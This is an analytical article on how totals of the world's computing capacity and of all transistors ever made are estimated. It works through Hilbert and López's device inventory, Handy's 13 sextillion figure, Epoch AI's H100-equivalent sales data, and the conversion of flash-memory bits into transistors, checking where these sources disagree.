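# Estimating the World's Computing Capacity and Transistor Count, and How Far to Trust the Totals

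## What the totals count and the units they use

An estimate of the world's computing capacity may total the computing devices or parts that exist, the arithmetic they could perform, or the data they could hold. No office keeps such a count, so researchers and industry analysts build the totals from shipment statistics, company accounts and technical specifications.

Three totals are cited often. Laws (2018), in *13 Sextillion & Counting*, reported for the Computer History Museum an analyst's estimate that the semiconductor industry had shipped 13 sextillion transistors by April 2018. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López's inventory, published in *Science* in 2011, put the capacity of the world's general-purpose computers in 2007 at 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to artificial intelligence, adds up sales of specialised AI chips.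 Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the running total at more than 15 million "H100-equivalents". The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that release to 8 January 2026.

| Total | What it counts | Date | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 sextillion transistors | Every transistor made since late 1947, working or scrapped | April 2018 | Speed, and whether the device still exists |
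| 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second | Personal computers, servers, supercomputers, games consoles, phones, pocket calculators | 2007 | Graphics processors and the chips inside appliances, cars and modems |
| More than 15 million H100-equivalents | AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Announced January 2026 | All other computers, and smaller makers of AI chips |

It is tempting to divide the third figure by the second and call the result growth. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so 15 million of them come to 3 × 10^22, nearly 5,000 times the 2007 figure. But the 2026 total consists almost wholly of graphics processors and their close relatives, which the 2007 figure excluded, so the two totals have hardly a type of device in common. The exclusion was a large one even then. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's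 Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, put all the computers they could count in 2007, embedded chips included, at 196 × 10^18 instructions per second, of which general-purpose machines supplied 3 percent. (Three percent of 196 is 5.9, not 6.4; rounding and small revisions between the two publications would cover the gap.)

### The units

A transistor is an electronic switch. In the most common type, a voltage on a metal electrode creates an electric field that controls the current through the silicon beneath it. A chip contains millions to hundreds of billions of transistors, some in the logic circuits that calculate and others in the memory cells that hold data. A transistor count includes both, so it measures manufacturing output. Two chips with the same count can differ greatly in speed, since one may be mostly memory.

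An instruction is a single step that a processor carries out, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or comparing two values. Older statistics give processor speed in instructions per second (IPS) or millions of instructions per second (MIPS). These units don't compare different processor designs precisely, because one design may do in a single instruction what another does in three.

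A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers that can have a fractional part. Writers often confuse FLOP, the number of operations, with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. A chip running at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a full day performs about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

The speed of a chip also depends on precision, the number of bits (64, 32, 16, 8 or 4) it uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser and, on most chips, the arithmetic faster. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that published ratings for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and are exactly double that at 8 bits. A speed quoted without its precision can therefore be off by a factor of two, even without other errors. All of these ratings are peak rates, the highest speeds the specification allows,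 and chips run slower than this in practice.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses the computing capacity of different AI chips as a number of H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. The Ascend 910B, at 560 to 800 trillion 8-bit operations per second against the H100's 1,979 trillion, counts as 0.28 to 0.40 of an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Both rates in the calculation are "dense" ratings, which assume that the chip skips no zeros to save time. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because the major AI laboratories now use that format widely, both to train models and to run them. It expects the choice to matter little in most cases, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed of every chip. It also calls the measure an imperfect proxy,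 because real performance can differ from the specification.

Stored data is measured in bits, each a single 0 or 1, and bytes, each 8 bits. Hilbert and López count storage in optimally compressed bytes, the bytes that remain after the data is compressed with the best methods available in a reference year. Comparisons with brains also use the synaptic operation, which is one nerve impulse reaching one synapse, the junction between two nerve cells.

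The numbers are large enough to need prefixes. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) gives the official list in *The International System of Units (SI)*, and ibiblio's *Metric and SI Unit Prefixes* lists them with the American number names.

| Prefix | Power of ten | American name |
|---|---|---|
| mega | 10^6 | million |
| giga | 10^9 | billion |
| tera | 10^12 | trillion |
| peta | 10^15 | quadrillion |
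| exa | 10^18 | quintillion |
| zetta | 10^21 | sextillion |
| yotta | 10^24 | septillion |

So 13 sextillion transistors are 13 × 10^21, and 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second are 6.4 exa-IPS. However, "sextillion" means 10^36 in German and several other languages. Programmers have also long used "kilo" for 1,024, although NIST, the American standards agency, reserves the prefixes strictly for powers of ten. The difference between the two usages is 2 percent at kilo, but it compounds with each larger prefix and reaches 15 percent at exa and 18 percent at zetta.

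### Capacity as a sum over devices

Nearly every total rests on one identity:

capacity = sum over device types of (number in use × performance of each)

Hilbert and López use "performance" for a single device and "capacity" for the sum across devices. A storage total multiplies the number of devices in use by the bytes each one holds. A count of transistors made multiplies the number of chips ever produced by the number of transistors on each. When nobody has counted the devices, a variant of the method multiplies money spent by performance per dollar.

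Nvidia's sales in the first quarter of 2025 illustrate the calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the company sold about 329,000 H100s and H200s (1 H100e each), 362,000 H20s, a slowed-down model for the Chinese market (0.15 each), and 521,000 next-generation B200s (2.53 each). In millions of H100e, that is 0.33 + 0.05 + 1.32, or 1.70, from 1.21 million chips. The H20s made up 30 percent of the chips but 3 percent of the capacity. Estimating capacity from the number of chips alone, or by giving every chip an average performance guessed from the best-known model, would have produced a large error.

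Researchers have to decide which types of device to count. Hilbert and López left a computer's working memory out of their storage total because it exists to assist calculation rather than to keep data for later. They admit that classifying it as either storage or computation could be justified.

### Made, installed and used

Laws's total includes every transistor ever made, even those in a radio thrown away in 1965, so it can only rise. Installed capacity is what all existing devices could do if they ran at their peak rate all the time. Estimates of it have to exclude devices that have been scrapped and those that haven't been plugged in yet.

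The second subtraction matters for AI chips because so many of them are new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to go from delivery to operation, about 16 million H100e were running at that date; if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. The January announcement gave a lower sales total, "more than 15 million", probably because the data were incomplete. According to the notes to the sales table Epoch AI compiled that month, the accounts behind its Nvidia estimates for the last quarter of 2025 ran only to 26 October. Sales were growing so fast that two months of missing data lowered the total by millions of H100e. The date on a total is often its publication date, and the underlying data can be considerably older.

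Utilisation is the share of installed capacity that does useful work, and for ordinary computers it is small. Hilbert and López multiplied the capacity of general-purpose computers by the hours people reported using them, and got 6 to 9 percent of installed capacity over two decades. Even this overstates utilisation, because it counts a processor waiting for the next keystroke as fully in use.

Their figures for the internet, where they had data at each stage, show most clearly how far the measures can differ. If every subscription in 2007 had run at its promised speed around the clock, traffic would have totaled 13.6 zettabytes for the year. Counting only the 1.6 hours a day that people reported being online reduces that to 907 exabytes. The main networks actually carried about 68 exabytes, one two-hundredth of the first figure. All three are defensible measures of how much the world's internet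 connections could carry or did carry in 2007. "What to measure is a question of interest, not one of validity," they write, which is right as long as the reader knows which measure a figure uses.

### From yearly sales to the stock

Sales figures are much more common than statistics on devices in use. Sales are a flow, the amount added per year, but estimators usually want the stock, the amount in existence at a given date. Estimating the stock from sales requires a growth rate and a device lifetime.

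Call this year's sales F, measured in units of capacity. If sales grow by a factor g each year, last year's sales were F/g, those of the year before F/g^2, and so on back. If each device lasts L years and then goes to scrap, only the last L years of sales survive, and

stock = F × (1 + 1/g + 1/g^2 + … + 1/g^(L−1))

When sales are flat (g = 1), every term in the bracket is 1 and the stock is L × F. For any other g, the bracket adds up to (1 − 1/g^L) / (1 − 1/g). With a three-year lifetime, the stock is 3F if sales are flat, but at g = 3.3 it is (1 + 0.30 + 0.09) × F, or about 1.4F.

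| Yearly growth factor g | Devices last 3 years | Devices last 6 years | Devices last forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat sales) | 3.00 F | 6.00 F | no limit |
| 1.61 | 2.01 F | 2.49 F | 2.64 F |
| 2.5 | 1.56 F | 1.66 F | 1.67 F |
| 3.3 | 1.39 F | 1.43 F | 1.43 F |

For the same current sales, faster growth means a smaller stock, because less was sold in earlier years. It also makes the assumed lifetime matter less. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the life of an AI chip at between three and six years, though people in the industry dispute the figure. Assuming six years instead of three raises the stock by only 3 percent at g = 3.3, but doubles it if sales are flat. Epoch AI can therefore ignore retirements with little error, but doing the same for a product whose sales had levelled off would give an estimate that was far too high. The second row uses the 61 percent a year at which Hilbert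 and López found general-purpose computing capacity growing between 1986 and 2007, since stock and sales rise at the same rate under steady growth. At that rate, assuming six years instead of three still raises the stock by about a quarter.

The growth factor is less certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI derived the 3.3 figure by fitting a trend to quarterly sales since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. A newer estimate, dated 29 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. With a three-year life, lowering the factor from 3.3 to 2.5 raises the stock from 1.39F to 1.56F, or 12 percent. The uncertainty in F is larger, because most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If they are off by the same factor every year, the stock is off by that factor too.

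The formula works tolerably well, even though real markets have neither the steady growth nor the fixed hardware lifespan it assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, so two-thirds of the year-end stock was sold that year, and the stock was 1.5F. Additions grew 2.7-fold that year, and four years of sales at g = 2.7 would give 1.56F. The estimated ratio is a little lower, as one would expect after the surge of 2023, which left the earliest years with an even smaller share of the stock than steady growth implies.

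### Who wants such totals

Economists use these totals to compare digital growth with the growth of everything else. Hilbert and López found that general-purpose computing capacity grew about ten times as fast as world output between 1986 and 2007, while broadcasting capacity only kept pace with output. Governments want to know how their countries compare with others. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of the largest American site. Comparing the number of chips at the two sites would mean little.

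Forecasters want to know how much more computing power AI developers could obtain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 20 to 30 percent of what was running in the world, depending on how long chips take to install. In its illustration, two companies start with a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. They would hold about 80 percent of the total within five years, and after that they could grow no faster than the chip industry. A forecaster who divides by chips sold instead of chips running will underestimate the companies' share and predict this limit too late.

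## Counting the transistors made and those still in use

The figure of 13 sextillion transistors comes from Jim Handy, an industry analyst, who had earlier estimated in *Forbes* on 26 May 2014 that 2.9 sextillion had shipped since 1947. Laws, who reported the higher figure in April 2018, gives no method for the update. *How Many Transistors Have Ever Shipped?*, Firdaus's summary of Handy's article, gives two of the inputs to the earlier estimate, both from industry statistics on memory chips: about 16 billion gigabytes of DRAM since the early 1990s, and 125 billion gigabytes of NAND flash since the early 2000s. The result was 2,913,276,327,576,980,000,000 transistors, but inputs this coarse support "about 3 sextillion" at best.

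Memory chips are still the right place to start because they contain most of the world's transistors and the industry reports their sales in bits, which convert to transistors by simple rules.

### From bits to transistors

DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor, with one transistor to connect it to the rest of the chip. SRAM, the faster memory inside processors, usually takes six transistors per bit.

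Flash memory keeps its data when the power is off, and phones, memory cards and solid-state drives all use it. A flash cell is a single transistor with a layer that traps charge, and the amount of trapped charge sets the voltage at which the transistor switches on. Depending on the product, each cell has two, four, eight or sixteen distinguishable levels of charge, which store one, two, three or four bits respectively.

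All other chips go into a third term, which is easiest to estimate from wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips in batches:

transistors = DRAM bits + (flash bits ÷ bits per cell) + (logic wafers × transistors per wafer)

SRAM needs no term of its own as long as it sits on processor chips, because the wafer estimate already includes it.

The divisor for flash, which is the number of bits per cell, affects the result more than anything else in the formula. A two-terabyte flash module that Micron introduced in 2022 stores 16 trillion bits at three bits per cell, so it contains 5.3 trillion transistors. Counting its bits as transistors would triple that figure, and with four-bit cells the same mistake would quadruple the count.

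The logic term is harder to estimate, but errors in it affect the total less. Calculating it from the number of chips sold requires guessing the average transistor count per chip, because products range from single-transistor power switches to processors with billions of transistors. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *More Than 1 Trillion Semiconductors Sold Annually for the First Time Ever* (2019) gives sales of 1.004 trillion semiconductors for 2018.

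Groeneveld (2023), in *Astronomical Scaling*, estimated transistor production from wafer counts instead. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, made 13 million wafers in 2022 with roughly 3 trillion transistors each, or 0.04 sextillion in total. TSMC had about 40 percent of the market, so scaling up to the whole industry gives 0.1 sextillion, which is too high because other companies' wafers were less dense. As a cross-check, he multiplied 72 million raw 12-inch wafers by about 1 trillion transistors each and got 0.07 sextillion. His final estimate was about 0.08 sextillion.

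The cross-check is flawed because raw wafers also supply the memory factories. *NAND, HDD and Tape Storage Technology Trends* (Lauhoff and Decad, 2024), a set of IBM slides with yearly shipments, shows flash alone taking about 20 million wafers a year in the early 2020s. The correction is small compared with the number of transistors in flash, which Groeneveld estimated from sales. Sales of $70 billion at $100 a terabyte mean 700 million terabytes, and at 2.6 trillion transistors per terabyte that is 1.8 sextillion, more than twenty times his logic figure. His slide wrongly labels this conversion "6 bits per cell". A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so 2.6 trillion cells hold about three bits each, and the 2.6 trillion figure is sound. The IBM slides give 631 exabytes for that year, 10 percent below his 700 exabytes.

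### Handy's totals against his inputs

Handy's 16 exabytes of DRAM are 0.13 sextillion bits, and his 125 exabytes of flash are 1.0 sextillion. Even if each flash bit had its own transistor, the two would account for only 1.1 sextillion transistors. The other 1.8 sextillion, well over half of his total, must come from elsewhere.

The inputs look sound. Flash shipments in the series from Lauhoff and Decad add up to 105 exabytes from 2008 to the end of 2013 and 168 by the end of 2014. At an even pace, they would have passed 125 exabytes in April 2014, a few weeks before Handy's article came out. The problem must be in the conversion or in whatever he added for other chips. Counting six transistors for every DRAM bit, as if it were SRAM, raises the total only to 1.8 sextillion. Handy may have used the growth of about 100 percent a year that Firdaus mentions to fill in the years before the statistics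 begin, but if sales doubled every year, all those years together would add no more than the first recorded year did. 1.8 sextillion transistors is more than twenty years of logic-chip output at the 2022 rate, and chips made before 2014 had far fewer transistors.

The 2018 update has the same problem on a larger scale. The total rose by 10.1 sextillion in a little under four years. Flash shipments from 2014 to 2017 came to 441 exabytes, or 3.5 sextillion bits. TrendForce (2025) relays an estimate from the *Commercial Times* that world DRAM output will reach 40 exabytes in 2026. If the industry had already made that much in each of those four years, DRAM would have added 1.3 sextillion, which is too little to fill the gap. Logic chips would have to supply the remaining 5.3 sextillion. About a trillion semiconductors are sold each year, including diodes, so each would need to average about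 1.3 billion transistors, compared with 7 billion in the main processor of a 2018 iPhone.

Handy's first total was 2.9 times the number of flash bits shipped by May 2014, and his second was 2.7 times the number shipped by April 2018. The ratio hardly changed while the total more than quadrupled, so he probably repeated in the second count whatever step inflated the first.

### The other published figures

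Dan Hutcheson, another semiconductor analyst, estimated yearly transistor production for *IEEE Spectrum* in 2015. Fourmilab's *Astronomical Numbers* (2015) quotes his estimate that 2.5 × 10^20 transistors (0.25 sextillion) were made in 2014, at an average of 8 trillion a second. The two rates are consistent, since a year has about 31.6 million seconds.

Webster (2011), in *Intel*, reported older figures from a speech by Paul Otellini, then Intel's chief executive, who put the world's transistors at 5 quintillion (0.005 sextillion) at the end of 2005 and 80 quintillion in 2010. The report gives his prediction for 2016 as 1.6 sextillion in one sentence, but as 1.2 sextillion in the headline and again near the end, where the number is written out in full. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Otellini described the rise from 2005 to 2010 as 15-fold, and another 15-fold rise from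 80 quintillion gives exactly 1.2 sextillion. He didn't make clear whether he meant transistors in existence or transistors ever made, but at that rate of growth it makes little difference. Even if devices lasted only three years, those scrapped would account for only a fifth of all transistors made.

The most recent and most puzzling figure comes from Michael Malone, who wrote in Alta Journal in 2024 or 2025 that production was "at least 20 trillion per second", or 0.63 sextillion a year. That is a quarter of the yearly rate implied by Handy's totals for 2014 to 2018, even though flash shipments had since grown about fivefold.

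Dividing each figure by the flash bits shipped over the same period puts them on a common footing.

| Figure | Period | Transistors (sextillion) | Flash bits shipped (sextillion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otellini | Total to 2010 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Handy | Total to May 2014 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Hutcheson | The year 2014 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Otellini's forecast | Total to 2016 | 1.2 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
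| Handy | Total to April 2018 | 13 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Groeneveld | The year 2022 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Alta Journal | A year, about 2024 | 0.63 | 6.9 | 0.09 |

(The flash totals start in 2008, except for Handy's own figure of 2014. Earlier shipments were small.)

Flash cells hold at most four bits each, so a count that includes all flash can't have fewer than 0.25 transistors per bit. Malone's figure implies a ratio far below that, which leaving out flash would largely explain. DRAM and logic chips alone accounted for roughly 0.4 sextillion transistors a year by then, within a factor of two of his number. Without knowing how he got that number, we can't rule out that he reused an old one.

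Otellini, Hutcheson and Groeneveld all fall between 0.4 and 0.6, the range expected from a count of flash *cells* holding two or three bits each. Hutcheson is unlikely to have reached 0.25 sextillion without including flash. All the DRAM ever shipped by early 2014 held 0.13 sextillion bits, so a single year's output was perhaps half of that at most, and logic chips can hardly have exceeded their 2022 level of 0.08 sextillion.

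Handy's ratio is therefore the outlier, at roughly five times the others. Differences in scope don't fully explain the gap. He already included flash, and counting its bits as transistors explains a factor of two or three at most.

### An updated count

*Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) puts flash shipments in 2025 at about 1,000 exabytes, or 8 sextillion bits, counting all flash chips and not only those in solid-state drives. If DRAM output is to reach 40 exabytes in 2026, about 33 exabytes is a reasonable figure for 2025. Logic output has presumably grown since 2022, and the table allows for an increase of 25 to 150 percent.

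| Part | Shipped in 2025 | Transistors (sextillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | About 1,000 exabytes | 2.0 (four bits per cell) to 2.7 (three bits) |
| DRAM | About 33 exabytes | 0.3 |
| Logic chips, with their SRAM | No direct count | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Total | | 2.4 to 3.1 |

The industry therefore made between 75 and 100 trillion transistors a second. Counting flash bits as transistors would have given a total of 8.4 sextillion for the year.

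Transistor output has grown more slowly than people expected ten years ago. Starting from Hutcheson's figure of 0.25 sextillion, Fourmilab assumed output would double every two years, which would have brought it to about 11 sextillion by 2025. Output actually grew ten- to twelvefold, doubling about every three years.

The shipment data are another source of error. ITCandor's *Raw storage sales grow 22% to $241b* puts combined sales of DRAM, flash and hard disks at 1.4 zettabytes in the year to September 2025. Lauhoff and Shahidi give more than 2.6 zettabytes for flash and hard disks in the calendar year. Their hard-disk figure alone exceeds ITCandor's total, so at least part of the disagreement is about disks. But if their flash figure is also double the true value, the estimate of 2025 output falls to between 1.4 and 1.8 sextillion transistors.

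The cumulative total starts with flash shipments. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2025) gives 867 exabytes for 2024, and adding the rest of the IBM series brings the total for 2008 to 2025 to about 5,450 exabytes, or 44 sextillion bits. Nobody publishes the average number of bits per cell for each year's output. Assuming two bits per cell up to 2016 and three afterwards is a plausible simplification, which gives 15 sextillion flash transistors. DRAM adds about 1.6 sextillion, if its output grew steadily from around 5 exabytes in 2014, and logic chips add perhaps 0.8 sextillion.

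The sum is about 17 sextillion transistors made by the end of 2025. It would be 13 sextillion if all flash had stored four bits per cell, and 24 sextillion if all of it had stored two. Applying Handy's ratio of 2.7 transistors per flash bit to the same shipments would give nearly 120 sextillion, so a new total in that range may reflect a different flash conversion rather than a surge in production.

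### How many are still in use

Groeneveld also estimated how many transistors were "alive" in 2022. He assumed that products last three years on average, multiplied that year's output by three and got 6 sextillion. This assumes flat sales, but flash shipments rose from 439 exabytes in 2020 to 631 in 2022. Adding up the three years' actual shipments gives about 5 sextillion.

The same sum for the end of 2025 gives about 8 sextillion transistors in use if they last three years and about 13 sextillion if they last six, which is between half and three-quarters of all the transistors ever made. Raising the assumed lifetime from three years to six increases the transistor stock by about 60 percent, a much larger effect than it has for AI chips.

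When yearly shipments are available, adding them up is safer than putting an average growth rate into the stock formula. Flash shipments grew an average of 32 percent a year from 2012 to 2025, and at that rate six years of shipments would total 3.3 times the latest year's. But growth slowed to about 17 percent a year after 2022, so the actual six-year total is 4.3 times the latest year's. The formula would have missed almost a quarter of the flash in use.

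Whatever lifetime is assumed, "in use" is ambiguous for flash. A memory card in a drawer holds its data without power, and some cells in a half-empty drive may never have stored anything.

### The afterlife of 13 sextillion

The 2018 total still circulates without its date. On 1 April 2024, when the figure was six years old, the chip industry's trade association SEMI gave it in the present tense as Handy's estimate of all the transistors manufactured since 1947, in *Vast Universe of Transistors, Worm-bot Innovation, Glass-Based Processor Enhancement* (2024). Kohli (2025), in *Final transistor count update of 2025*, gave it as the current number in December 2025 and described it as 13 followed by 22 zeros, which is 130 sextillion; the correct number of zeros is 21. The error probably came from the exponent in 1.3 × 10^22.

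The stale figure has become more accurate with age. If each flash memory cell counts as one transistor, the world had made only about 3 sextillion transistors by April 2018 and passed 13 sextillion around the middle of 2024, so SEMI's sentence happened to be close to the truth when it appeared.

Hutcheson's numbers were also misreported. Motherboard changed his 8 trillion transistors a second to "about one trillion", and compared the year's output to 25 times the number of stars in the Milky Way. The galaxy has about 400 billion stars, so that comparison only works for one second's output. Even Laws wrote that the total grows by "multiple billions every day", when Handy's figures imply about 7 billion billion. Readers don't sense when numbers this large are wrong, but a quick division catches most of the errors.

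### Why the count says little about computing

Almost all of these transistors store data. Logic chips account for between 3 and 8 percent of the transistors made worldwide in 2025. Even in the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer built only for calculation and the world's fastest in 2016, memory accounts for 97 percent of the transistors, with about 12 quadrillion in DRAM and about 400 trillion in the processors. That figure excludes long-term storage.

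Much of that small share is memory too. In the last of Digital Equipment Corporation's Alpha processors, 90 percent of the transistors were in the cache, the on-chip SRAM that holds frequently used data. The proportion was similarly high in the MP944, a set of chips designed for the F-14 fighter in 1970, which had 74,442 transistors, only 5,360 of them outside its memory.

The total number of transistors has little to do with speed, as phones illustrate. Apple's A16 processor has about 16 billion transistors, according to Groeneveld. A phone using it has another 340 billion if it has 128 gigabytes of flash at three bits per cell, or 2.7 trillion if it has a terabyte. The terabyte phone contains about seven times as many transistors overall but runs programs no faster.

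The chips that train and run AI systems account for very little of the transistor count. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors and counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. If other AI chips have a similar ratio of transistors to H100-equivalents, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 contain about 0.0016 sextillion transistors, excluding attached memory. That is less than a thousandth of the transistors the industry made in 2025 alone, and most of the rest were in flash memory.

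## Adding up the world's devices one type at a time

Researchers measure computing itself by counting the machines in use and assigning a speed to each kind. The fullest such count, by Hilbert and López, follows 60 technologies for storing, communicating and computing information from 1986 to 2007. It draws on more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them for computing. *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* (López and Hilbert, 2012) sets out the sources and assumptions in 302 pages.

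The computing part covers nine types of device. Six count as general-purpose, because the user decides what to do with them: personal computers, servers and mainframes, supercomputers, games consoles, mobile phones and handheld organisers, and pocket calculators. The other three are application-specific chips, which do one kind of task inside other equipment. Microcontrollers run appliances and parts of cars, digital signal processors convert between analog and digital signals in modems and CD players, and graphics processing units (GPUs) draw the picture on a monitor.

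According to *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by …* (Hilbert, 2014), the computing data have a separate count and typical speed for each of 66 subtypes, because speeds vary widely within a family. Personal computers supplied 66 percent of general-purpose capacity in 2007, or 4.2 × 10^18 instructions per second. If a billion were in use, which is about right for that time, the average machine ran at 4,200 million instructions per second (MIPS).

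| Year | General-purpose (IPS) | Application-specific (IPS) | Total (IPS) | General-purpose share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3.0 × 10^14 | 4.3 × 10^14 | 7.3 × 10^14 | 41% |
| 1993 | 4.4 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 20% |
| 2000 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 16% |
| 2007 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 3% |

The totals, and the shares for 1986 and 2007, come from Hilbert and López. The split for 1993 and 2000 follows from the growth rates in Hilbert's 2014 article. The general-purpose share halved between 1986 and 1993 and changed little until 2000. It then fell sharply because the capacity of application-specific chips doubled every year from 2000 to 2007. Hilbert attributes most of that growth to graphics chips.

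Hilbert and López give two growth rates for general-purpose capacity, 58 percent a year in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011) and 61 percent in their 2012 article. The first is probably growth per person and the second growth of the total, since world population grew about 1.5 percent a year over the period and 1.58 × 1.015 is 1.60. The two published rates also differ by a similar amount for application-specific chips (83 and 86 percent) and storage (23 and 25 percent), although telecommunication is at 28 percent in both. The 2012 article mentions small changes to the 2007 figures, so the higher rate could instead be a correction, but that seems less likely. Going from 3.0 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^18 in 21 years takes growth of 61 percent a year, so that is the rate to use with the totals.

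Most of the growth came from faster machines. Hilbert splits each year's growth into an increase in the number of devices and an increase in their average speed, which multiply together:

growth in capacity = growth in number × growth in average speed

For general-purpose machines this is 1.08 × 1.49 = 1.61, and for application-specific chips 1.14 × 1.63 = 1.86. Over the whole period, the number of general-purpose machines rose about fivefold and their average speed more than 4,000-fold. (One sentence in the article gives 86 and 61 percent as growth in the *number* of devices, but its own table has 14 and 8 percent.)

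The split also shows that speeds go out of date faster than device counts. Using device counts from two years earlier makes the total 14 percent too low, while using speeds from two years earlier makes it too low by a factor of 2.2.

### Which machines count as computers

Adding three kinds of embedded chip to the general-purpose computers multiplied the 2007 total by 30, a larger effect than any other choice in the study. There was no obvious rule for which devices to include. Hilbert and López remark that in theory a complete list would include every dice cup and roulette wheel, since each is an application-specific random number generator. They left out simple logic chips and many other semiconductors because three prominent kinds were enough to show that embedded chips had more capacity than general-purpose computers and that the gap was widening. The larger total is therefore a minimum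 for the devices it was meant to represent, whereas they consider the general-purpose inventory complete.

The line between general-purpose and application-specific devices has also moved. In 2007 a graphics chip (GPU) counted as application-specific because it was used to run the display. That same year Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers run other calculations on its GPUs, and AI developers now depend on successors to those chips. GPUs had been the largest part of the total since the mid-1990s. If they supplied even half of it in 2007, reclassifying them would have raised general-purpose capacity about sixteenfold. A modern inventory that kept the old definitions would count most of the world's AI hardware as application-specific.

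Small devices matter more in the early years. Pocket calculators held 41 percent of general-purpose capacity in 1986, according to Popular Science's *All the Digital Data In the World Is Equivalent to One Human Brain*. General-purpose machines were also 41 percent of the total that year, so calculators had about 17 percent of everything counted. Leaving them out would hardly change the 2007 figure but would lower the starting point, raising the growth rate from 61 to 65 percent a year. Counting calculators as computers therefore affects the growth rate more than any assumption about supercomputers, which made up about 0.3 percent of general-purpose capacity in 2007.

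### Why the unit is MIPS

Hilbert and López measured speed in MIPS on Dhrystone 1.1, a version of a short 1984 test program that does no floating-point arithmetic. By convention, a machine scores 1 MIPS if it runs the program as fast as a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer introduced in 1977. So 6.4 × 10^18 "instructions per second" strictly means that the world's general-purpose computers were together as fast as 6.4 trillion VAXes on this program, regardless of how many instructions they actually executed.

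Hilbert and López chose MIPS because the data existed. It was by far the most common measure of speed in the 1980s and 1990s, and for some chips it was the only one available. They acknowledge that the score depends on processor architecture and on the speed of input and output, so it can favour some designs over others. MicroDesign Resources, the publisher of *Microprocessor Report*, ran into the same shortage of data when it charted the speed of Intel-type processors back to 1979. The 8088 and 80286 had only Dhrystone scores, while the 386 had a score on a newer test, SPECint89, and later chips had scores on SPECint92.

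SPEC tests use real applications, which makes them more realistic than Dhrystone, but the organisation behind them replaces the programs every few years. Hilbert and López rejected them because the scores aren't comparable over time. That problem is smaller than they suggest, because scores from different versions can be linked. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) joined the 2000, 2006 and 2017 versions into one series by using machines that had scores on more than one version. If such a machine scores 10 on the old test and 4 on the new one, multiplying all new scores by 2.5 puts them on the old scale. Even a joined series wouldn't have suited Hilbert and López's inventory, which had to include consoles and phones, because SPEC scores come mostly from high-end servers.

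The linked series shows another reason it is hard to assign a speed to recent machines. Until about 2005, a processor's speed on one task and its total throughput rose together. Then manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Coyle and Hampton found that single-task speed grew more slowly from about 2005, while throughput kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015. A capacity total has to use throughput, because a score from one core leaves out the others. The scores improved about a hundredfold after 2000, or about 23 percent a year. The average general-purpose device sped up more than twice as fast between 1986 and 2007, at 49 percent a year, but that rate is for all general-purpose devices and the scores are for server processors.

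GPUs and supercomputers are rated in FLOP/s, so Hilbert and López converted these ratings to MIPS. No conversion is exact, because the two units measure different kinds of work. This hardly matters for supercomputers, but it matters a great deal for GPUs. If GPUs supplied at least half of the 196 × 10^18 total, doubling their conversion factor would raise that total by 50 percent or more without changing the figures for personal computers, consoles and phones. A GPU's rating is also normally a theoretical peak, whereas a Dhrystone score is measured. The general-purpose total is therefore much more reliable than the total that includes GPUs, and "2 × 10^20" is best treated as an order of magnitude.

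Neither total accounts for improvements in software. A computer in 2007 could do things with 1 MIPS that were impossible with 1 MIPS in 1986, because programmers had found better algorithms. Hilbert and López estimate that an algorithm twice as fast is worth about a year and a half of hardware progress. To include these gains, they would have needed to know which algorithms every kind of device runs and how often, and nobody collects those statistics.

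### From installed capacity to hours of use

These figures all describe installed capacity. Hilbert and López estimated the share that people used, 6 to 9 percent, by working through the general-purpose machines one type at a time.

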